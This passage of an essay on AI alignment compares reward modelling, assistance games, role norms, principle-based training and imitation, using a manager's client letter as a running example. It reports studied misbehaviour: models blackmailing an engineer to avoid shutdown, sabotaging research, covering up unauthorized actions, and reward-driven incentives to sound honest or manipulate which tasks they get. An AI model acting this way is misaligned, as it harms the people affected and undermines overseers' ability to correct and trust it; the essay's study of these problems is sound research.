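For the manager's style, both of Leike and colleagues' assumptions look sound. The manager might take twenty minutes to write the letter but only one to notice that a draft sounds wrong. The archive and the manager's corrections give a reward model something to learn from. Learning from comparisons alone would be slow, though. Each backflip comparison took about four seconds, but if comparing two letters takes two minutes, 900 comparisons will take 30 hours. A reward model built on a language model should need fewer, because it doesn't have to learn from the manager what a letter is.

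Judging the delivery date, by contrast, takes as much work as writing it, because the manager has to look up the order either way. Leike and colleagues accept that judging may be no easier than doing when the answer is as simple as yes or no. They add that judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. If the assistant attaches the shipping record to its draft, the manager can check the date in seconds.

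Their wider remedy is recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on simpler tasks help people judge harder ones. To judge a novel, a person might use one helper to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. For the letter, one helper could check facts and another could list every promise in the draft. The helpers have to cover everything that matters, because if nobody judges some aspect of the work, training may push it in any direction. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the helpers' small errors would grow as each system helped to train the next.

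Suppose the draft says "we will make sure this never happens again". The manager and the client both like the sentence. Six weeks later another delivery is late, and the client quotes the letter back. A comparison made on the first day would have rewarded the sentence. A helper that listed the draft's promises might have caught it, since anyone who knows the firm's delivery record could have seen the risk.

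Other harm comes without warning, as when the client slowly loses patience with letters that are courteous but impersonal, and then leaves. Silver and Sutton would point out that only the outcome shows this, but a single firm has few outcomes to learn from. Suppose 5 per cent of clients leave after a good letter and 10 per cent after an impersonal one. The firm would need about 430 letters of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. With one complaint a week, that would take more than 16 years. Many firms could pool their results and get there much sooner, but they would learn what clients in general dislike, not what this client has come to expect from this manager.

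Leike and colleagues mention emails that "a personal assistant should never write", and a system has to learn to avoid these without sending one first. The prejudgement that Silver and Sutton criticise is an advantage here, because when a manager rejects a draft that names the colleague at fault, the assistant can learn from the rejection before the client or the colleague has read the draft.

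## Does it help if the AI is unsure what the person wants?

A reward model gives every draft a single score, even when little evidence supports that score. An assistant trained on that score will send the top-scoring letter whether the manager's past choices favour it strongly or only slightly. The assistant could instead track how unsure it is about the manager's goal and take this into account when deciding what to do.

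Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and an AI system act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. The reward at each step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the situation, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the system (a robot, in the paper), and θ (theta) is whatever the system would need to know about the person's goal. The system starts with a probability for each possible θ, called its belief, and updates it by watching what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the pair can play as well as possible even if the system bases its actions only on the present situation and this belief.

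In an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward they seem to be maximising. The method usually assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never show where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the heat. In an assistance game, the person has a reason to teach, since both players gain when the system understands the goal.

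In the paper's example, a person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. For the same reason, the manager can benefit from spending five minutes explaining a correction to a letter, even if making the correction would take only one minute.

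### Asking, waiting or acting

Suppose the assistant has written a brief letter and a warm one, and is 70 per cent sure that the manager wants the brief one. Sending the right letter earns 10 points, sending the wrong one loses 10, and asking loses 1 because it interrupts the manager. Sending the brief letter earns 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points on average. If the manager's answer makes clear which letter is right, asking first earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, so the assistant should ask.

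If p is the assistant's confidence in its best guess, acting is worth 20p − 10. This exceeds 9 only when p is above 0.95. If the wrong letter lost 90 points instead of 10, the assistant would have to be more than 99 per cent sure to act without asking. The threshold follows from the rewards and the probabilities, so nobody has to write a rule about when to ask.

Waiting can be better still if the manager is about to write to the same client about something else, because the assistant could read that message first. If the delay takes off half a point and the message makes the choice obvious, waiting is worth 9.5.

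The assistant can also learn from what the manager does. Suppose managers who want brief letters delete a long apology from a draft 80 per cent of the time, and managers who want warm letters do so 20 per cent of the time. One deletion raises the assistant's confidence that the manager wants a brief letter from 70 to 90 per cent, which still isn't enough to send the letter without asking. A second deletion, in another draft, raises it to 97 per cent, which is enough.

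Preference training usually fits the reward before optimising it, which separates learning from acting. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued for combining the two in a single policy, which can then choose an action partly to learn what the person wants. As *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes, such an assistant can reduce its uncertainty where it matters for its decisions. If the brief letter and the warm letter both offer a phone call, the assistant doesn't need to find out how much the manager likes phone calls.

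### Building a house without seeing the plan

For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games, with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a building task based on Minecraft with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the player sees a transparent blueprint of the house. The player and assistant together gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose a point for each mistake.

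A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated prediction from action. Their network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. A search adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these estimates to compare possible sequences of moves. The developers pick the house for each training game, so they can correct the network's estimates of it.

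The assistant was tested with a simulated player and then with 16 people. Each person built the same house several times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate people, and with an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Simulated player's building actions | Share of house built by assistant | People's helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
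| Trained by imitation | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

The 16 people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero broke the rest.

The results show that a system can solve a large assistance game, but not that this works better than preference training. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full comparison because people would find it hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The imitation-trained assistant was also a weak comparison, since it learned from recordings of an expert assistant in only nine games. And although the blueprint was hidden from the assistant, the goal wasn't tacit, because the player could see exactly which block went where.

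### Questions from language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched how to use the approach with language models. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would replace the blueprint. One model would play a person with that task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. The judge would see the description, so an assistant could not score well just by convincing the simulated person that the work was done.

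In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model in much this way, though they did not call it an assistance game. They took very detailed descriptions of pictures, split each into separate details, hid some and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The reward was the share of hidden details the assistant recovered.

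They then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people used assistants to reproduce reference images over 456 sessions. With the trained assistant, people's images matched the references significantly better, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. However, participants could answer any question by looking at the reference image, whereas a manager asked what makes a letter sound like them has nothing to look up.

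*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models without extra training. In its method, REVOIR, a model writes several guesses at what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each question would improve its action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs a penalty for asking.

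The tests of REVOIR used cooking tasks in which a simulated user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences to draw on, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also beat a system that asked at every opportunity, by about 6 points. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less when they were set to reason for longer.

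Some methods, including the one in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), choose questions by how much the answers would reduce uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that a question can reduce uncertainty a lot without improving the result. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more, even if the question about food would reduce uncertainty more.

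REVOIR also allows for users correcting a mistake afterwards. Suppose the manager reads every letter before it goes out, and swapping the brief letter for the warm one takes 2 points off the value, for the manager's time. Showing the brief letter first is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, more than the 9 for asking. In a question-answering test where users could make corrections, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and it was the only method whose total of questions and corrections fell. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users, and it looks only one question ahead.

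### If the manager hasn't decided

An assistance game assumes that the person already knows θ, but the manager may have no settled goal to discover. They may have a firm view about refunds, a vague one about tone, and two conflicting views about frankness. Suppose the assistant asks what matters most in the letter and the manager says "keeping the client happy". If the assistant assumes that the manager knows the true reward, it should stop doubting this answer once the manager confirms it, and it may then give away whatever the client asks for. If it treats the answer as a rough summary, it will ask about awkward cases, such as whether the letter should blame a colleague if that would please the client.

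One reply is to model a person who is still learning what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a simulated person repeatedly chooses among options and learns how good each one is only by trying it. An assistant that took this learning into account helped most of the simulated learners, while one that treated their early choices as settled preferences sometimes left them worse off than having no assistant. For example, a manager who tries a jokey letter once, to see how it feels, would not want an assistant that made jokes from then on.

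This reply works if experience will eventually show the manager what they prefer. It doesn't help if the manager's judgements would still conflict after they had tried every option, because no single reward would then fit those judgements. Further questions could help the manager decide, but the answers would partly create the goal, and the assistant's phrasing could influence it.

### Misreading the manager

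The assistant also needs to know how the manager's behaviour reveals what they want, which it can't learn from behaviour alone. *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, by the bandit paper's first author, points out that anything a person does could reflect a preference, a bias or a mixture of the two.

Uncertainty protects the manager only while the assistant's model of the manager is roughly right. Suppose the manager wants the warm letter, and the assistant assigns a 30 per cent probability to the brief one. It assumes that a brief draft is four times as likely to go unedited if the manager likes brief letters. But the manager is busy and approves everything unread. After three approved brief drafts, the assistant is over 96 per cent sure that the manager wants the brief letter. This is above the 95 per cent threshold, so it stops asking the question that would have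 corrected it.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated players as training partners for AI assistants. The two that only maximised reward finished over 95 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with those two performed worst. The best training partners combined imitation of real players with planning, and finished about as much of the house as people did.

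Researchers have relaxed other assumptions too. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve larger games without assuming that the person is rational. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues) dropped the assumption that the person can see what the robot believes. In its model, the person estimates the robot's beliefs from its actions. The method still fails if the person acts too randomly, because their actions then reveal too little about the goal.

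### Many people and many goals

Learning what people want also takes communication. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) studied how much a group of people and AI systems must exchange before their estimates of several objectives roughly agree. In the worst case, the number of bits grows at least in proportion to the number of objectives times the square of the number of participants. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and going from two participants to ten multiplies it by 25. The minimum applies even with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a short list of objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

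The result matters more for an assistant that serves a whole department than for one helping a single manager with a letter. It also describes a worst case and concerns agreement on every objective. An assistant needs only enough agreement to choose well, and a one-word answer was enough for that in the example with two letters.

Even with one person, though, learning to play well together has limits. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for a pair who play repeatedly. In the long run, these methods guarantee the pair about 63 per cent of the reward that the best joint policy would have earned. The paper proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable, though a particular pair may do much better.

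### A shortlist that leaves out the second-best route

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant can be more useful when it ranks options differently from its user. Alice, for example, has three possible routes, and only the best is any use to her. One time in ten she mistakes the second-best route for the best, but she never mistakes the third for it. If a map service ranks the routes by her preferences and shows her the top two, she picks the right one 90 per cent of the time. If it wrongly ranks the third route above the second, she sees the best and the worst, and always picks correctly.

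This is a good argument against building an assistant that just copies its user's preferences, but a weaker one against assistance games, where the assistant tries to get Alice the best result rather than rank routes as she would. If the assistant knew which routes she confuses, it would deliberately leave out the second one. The example depends on the shortlist including the best route, which a service with different preferences might leave out.

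### What the designers still have to supply

Assistance games answer part of claim 2. The manager doesn't have to write down a reward, but the designers have to supply a set of possible goals and a way to score the assistant's work under each. In the Minecraft task, one short rule scored all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Letters have no such rule, so the applications to language models describe goals in words and have another model judge the results. This suits the ban on refunds, which the manager could state if asked, but it suits the manager's style less well, because the same description would fit many other managers. The assistant could instead be unsure between several reward models fitted to the manager's letters, but its work would then depend on how good those models were.

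Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not answer claim 3 in the original theory. They work out the best pair of policies for players who can coordinate perfectly beforehand. They note that a coordination problem arises if several pairs are equally good, and leave it to future work. Even with a complete description of the manager's goal, the assistant would not know whether to send the letter or leave it in the folder.

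However, the same reasoning can cover habits if the designers treat the manager's routine as another unknown. If asking a question deducts 0.1 points, the assistant can expect 0.9 points on the first letter by asking, compared with 0.5 by guessing. It then knows the routine and can expect the full point on every later letter without asking again, as long as the manager keeps to that routine. A question about a convention can therefore be worth asking even when the penalty is larger than the expected gain on the current letter.

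## What can guide an AI collaborator besides a reward?

In an assistance game, the assistant asks questions to work out which reward to maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

They call the view they oppose "preferentist" and divide it into four theses:

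1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a reward or utility function can represent those preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, so developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system that serves several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

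Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with people's values. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most approaches to it assume at least two of these theses.

### The case against preferences

Preference training usually assumes that people make mistakes at random. In the standard model, the probability that someone chooses option c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β shows how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options and a β of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

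Real mistakes follow patterns, so a manager who approves drafts at the end of the day may overlook the same kind of error every time. Developers could try to learn the manager's mistakes along with the preferences, but choices alone don't separate the two. Utilities of 2 and 1 with a β of 1 predict the same choices as utilities of −2 and −1 with a β of −1, which describes a manager who tends to pick the letter they like less. That reading is absurd, but something other than the choices has to rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An edit that took the manager ten minutes would then count for more than an approval that took two seconds.

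They also think preferences are the wrong place to start, because people construct them from reasons and values. "Better than" is a thin concept that doesn't explain why one draft is better. Honesty, loyalty and tact are thick concepts, which describe a draft as well as judging it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The manager judges each draft separately for honesty, loyalty and tact, then trades these qualities off where willing, and finally chooses among the remaining drafts. A system that learned the separate judgements would be more likely to predict what the manager would think of an unfamiliar letter.

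The manager might be unable to rank a frank draft against a loyal one. Some decision theorists consider such gaps in preferences irrational because they seem to leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose the manager has a frank draft with a good closing line. Someone offers to swap it for the loyal draft, and the manager, having no preference, agrees. The manager is then offered the frank draft without the good closing line in exchange for the loyal one, agrees again, and ends up with a worse version of the original draft.

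Following recent work by the philosophers Thornley and Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that you can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, the manager would refuse the second swap. If the rule is reasonable, a person or an AI system can leave some values unranked without being irrational.

Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. A manager who reads the assistant's prose every day may come to like it, and an assistant that aims to satisfy the manager's preferences would then count its own influence as success. The later preference is the better guide if the manager has learned more about good letters, but if the manager's taste has only drifted, neither preference is obviously the right one.

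Combining several people's preferences raises further problems. Suppose that naming the colleague at fault is worth 2 points to the manager, who wants the complaint closed, 3 to the client, who wants an explanation, and −4 to the colleague. The total is +1, so a system that weighted everyone equally would name the colleague. Zhi-Xuan et al. doubt that one person's 3 and another's 4 are on the same scale. They also think that some people should be able to refuse. In their example, most users would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders might have a veto.

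Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using a reward as the complete guide for an assistant that works across many parts of someone's life, but they still accept rewards for narrower systems. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or check maths homework, they usually know how to weigh price against quality or time against comfort, so a reward can work well for a system limited to such a task.

### What the role of an assistant requires

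For a general assistant, they propose "the normative ideal of a good assistant" as the target. A good assistant does not assume it knows what its user wants, or that a preference from one situation applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It respects the user's values, which may conflict with what the user has just asked for, and it respects other people.

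Suppose the client's delivery was late because the firm lost the order, but one draft of the letter blames the courier. The manager rates this draft highly because it protects the firm and the colleague. Training on that rating would make such letters more common. A good assistant would tell the manager that the courier was not at fault, because its role includes some duty to the client and the courier, neither of whom rates the drafts.

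The manager's ratings also wouldn't show that the assistant should offer both the frank draft and the loyal one if the manager only ever saw one of them. They wouldn't show that the assistant should admit it hasn't checked the delivery date either, because an admission makes a draft look less finished. A furious manager who wants to insult the client may well give the insulting draft top marks that evening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an assistant might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger.

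The role does not determine how the letter should sound. Two excellent assistants who work for different managers will write differently, and no account of good assistance describes this manager's style. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but they treat this as separate from learning how to help. Their proposal therefore leaves claim 2 largely unchanged for style, but it offers an answer for conduct.

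They also argue that developers have been training on role norms all along without describing it that way. People who compare answers for an AI company usually judge which answer is more helpful, more truthful or less harmful, which are standards for a certain kind of work, rather than which answer they would enjoy. This suggests a simple change to preference training, in which developers ask the manager "Which draft would a good assistant show you?" instead of "Which draft do you prefer?" The manager might prefer the letter that blames the courier and still admit that a good assistant wouldn't write it. But changing the question wouldn't help the manager notice a wrong date, however it was worded.

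Deciding who sets the standards is harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to take part, but the client and the colleague can't meet to discuss every letter. People could agree in advance on norms for whole classes of system, or developers could use norms that people would agree to if asked. The second option takes much less effort, but someone has to guess what the absent colleague would accept. It is probably easier to guess that the colleague would reject being named to a client than to guess how many points they would deduct for it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes, but they argue for this without testing it.

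### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tried to train its Claude models on principles and the reasons for them. An earlier Anthropic study found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behaviour.

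The researchers began with about 10,000 examples of an AI system in a similar dilemma. An AI judge removed any example in which the system took the unethical option, so Claude Sonnet 4 trained only on good behaviour. For a second version, they generated the examples with added instructions, such as to think carefully about ethics and be open about uncertainty, then deleted the instructions before training. The system in these examples made the same choices but more often explained the ethical reasons for them.

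In a third set of examples, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI system. The user described how they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gave advice. Claude then rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rates below are averages over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

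| Training examples | Tokens | Bad behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good choices in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good choices with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Good choices with ethical reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the rewriting | – | 19% |

Showing the model what to do therefore had only a small effect, although the examples closely resembled the tests. Examples that included reasons worked much better. The advice contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas and worked just as well, even though its subject was further from the tests.

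The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. The added instructions also urged the system to be honest and to leave important decisions to people, and the rewriting may have improved the advice in several ways. "Reasons" here means the explanation the user reads, not a hidden chain of thought.

Anthropic also runs a broader automated audit that looks for bad behaviour in many other situations. Training a model on dilemmas like those in the tests made it misbehave less in the tests but not in the audit. The model trained on advice did best in the audit overall. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the similar dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of direct training risky because it makes a problem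 harder to detect without doing much to solve it.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI characters who behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a further experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

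### Whether principles carry over

Blackmail in a fictional test is only one kind of misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside language models, partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Many other parts of a model's training could have caused these incidents, so they don't show that teaching principles failed.

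OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result for training on documents. Training a model on documents that portrayed misaligned behaviour made it behave worse in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of conversation and agent work, models trained on documents portraying good or misaligned behaviour scored about the same. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so the results can both be right, but they show that a company can't rely on documents alone.

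In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world behaviour, and that nobody on the project checked whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

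These studies have a more basic limitation when applied to the client's letter. Almost everyone agrees that blackmail is wrong, and a language model has read a great deal saying so, so the training taught Claude to apply a norm it could already have stated. But the manager's expectations are local, and some are not written down.

Reasons might still help with expectations that the manager can explain. Suppose the manager says, "Don't name the colleague, because they can't answer the client themselves." From this the assistant could work out that it also shouldn't write "the order was entered incorrectly" if the client knows who enters the orders, but that it can name the colleague in a letter the colleague has asked to sign. It couldn't draw either conclusion from twenty old letters that happen not to name anyone. But the manager couldn't give a reason like this for most of what makes a letter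 sound like them, and a plausible reason invented on request could mislead the assistant.

### Copying a good colleague

If the manager can't explain their style, the assistant could copy someone who has mastered it, such as the long-serving deputy. Imitation training adjusts the policy to make each word in the deputy's letters more probable, given the situation and the words before it. Nobody has to score anything, and the deputy's unstated knowledge affects the policy because it affected the letters.

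An AI trained by imitation can copy the visible action but miss its purpose. This happened in *Teaching Claude Why* with the examples that showed good choices without reasons. That training was also imitation, though the examples came from a language model rather than people. The deputy's letters have the same weakness. If the deputy always rang the finance department before mentioning money, the archive would contain the letters but not the calls. An assistant that copied the letters would learn to discuss money without asking anyone.

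Experiments with human partners gave similar results. Laidlaw and colleagues' imitation-trained assistant built only 3 per cent of a house, and in Yang and colleagues' crossing game, the networks that imitated people did worse than one given written norms. Both studies used modest amounts of data, so imitators trained on a larger archive might do much better. But a pure imitator would still have no reason to improve on the deputy, or to notice when the deputy's way of working no longer suits the firm.

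### Agreeing on a plan

Partners can also settle their expectations while they work. Before writing anything, the assistant might propose to apologise for the delay, say nothing about refunds, offer a call on Friday and leave the draft in the folder. The manager might agree but move the call to Thursday.

Suppose the assistant would guess each of those four decisions correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would get all four right in 41 per cent of letters (0.8⁴). If the manager reads the plan properly and corrects any mistakes, all four will be right. If the plan leaves out one of the decisions, the chance of getting all four right falls to 80 per cent, because the assistant still has to guess that one.

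Agreement can create preferences and routines as well as reveal what the manager already wanted. The manager may have had no view about Friday until the assistant mentioned it, and the assistant's use of the folder becomes a shared routine because both have accepted it. This addresses claim 3, where two conventions receive the same score. Agreement also gives the manager something definite to check, since it is much easier to judge whether a draft offers a call on Thursday than whether it is a good letter.

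M R and colleagues' picture experiment supports the use of questions, although its participants could look up every answer. A plan has a different weakness, because the manager can correct only what it mentions, and an assistant that doesn't know about the colleague will leave them out. A tired manager may also confirm a plan as carelessly as they approve a draft. The client and the colleague take no part in agreeing the plan, so the role norms described earlier are needed to protect them.

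### Is it reward under another name?

Defenders of reward can answer that each of these methods still needs someone or something to judge success. Kutasov and colleagues used an AI judge to filter their examples, further AI judgement to rewrite the advice, and tests to decide which training had worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their ten problems partly because a benchmark could show whether a remedy worked. An agreed plan is also useful only if someone can tell whether the assistant followed it.

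Methods that guide an AI by something other than a reward still tend to use rewards during training. M R and colleagues taught their model to ask questions by rewarding it for the details it recovered. Anthropic follows training on its documents and advice with reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods don't replace good rewards. They report similar effects from using the same dilemmas in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. For their purpose, the content of the training seems to have mattered more than whether it used a reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves name preference training on standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness as one path towards their ideal.

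Any behaviour maximises some reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can describe even an agent that does nothing this way. A defender of reward optimisation can therefore say that an assistant following norms is maximising a reward for following norms, but this is only trivially true and doesn't help developers build the assistant.

The choice of method changes what developers build when it affects how the system searches. Imitation training scores the network on the probability it gives to the deputy's words, never on its own drafts. Even if that probability is called a reward, the network doesn't try ten thousand letters in search of a higher score, so it can't discover that promising refunds pleases clients. If developers instead have a judge rate drafts for honesty and train the assistant to raise that rating, the training again searches for drafts that score well, and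 the assistant may learn only to sound honest. Role norms don't protect against the problem in claim 4 once training maximises a score for following them. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that teaching Claude principles would stop it from cheating in training that encourages cheating.

Another difference is that an assistant maximising reward across many kinds of work has a reason to influence which tasks it gets. Suppose it earns 9 points on average for a thank-you letter and 6 for answering a complaint. If it maximises its weekly total, it gains an average of 3 points whenever it persuades the manager to give it a thank-you letter instead of a complaint. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. Making the reward depend on the task doesn't remove the incentive, because the assistant still adds up rewards across tasks.

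Developers could subtract the average reward for each task, so that both kinds of letter earn 0 on average and the assistant gains nothing by steering the manager. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this kind of balancing may work. But if the assistant gets better at complaints and starts to average 7 on them, each complaint will earn 1 point more than a thank-you letter until someone updates the averages. That gives the assistant a reason to seek out angry clients.

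Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an assistant that ranks outcomes only when the manager has set the same tasks in the same order. It would try to write the best possible answer to a complaint, but it wouldn't rank a week of complaints against a week of thank-you letters, even if it got better at answering complaints. A single total for each week can't represent this, because the totals would either tie or put one week above the other. The researchers say it remains unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.
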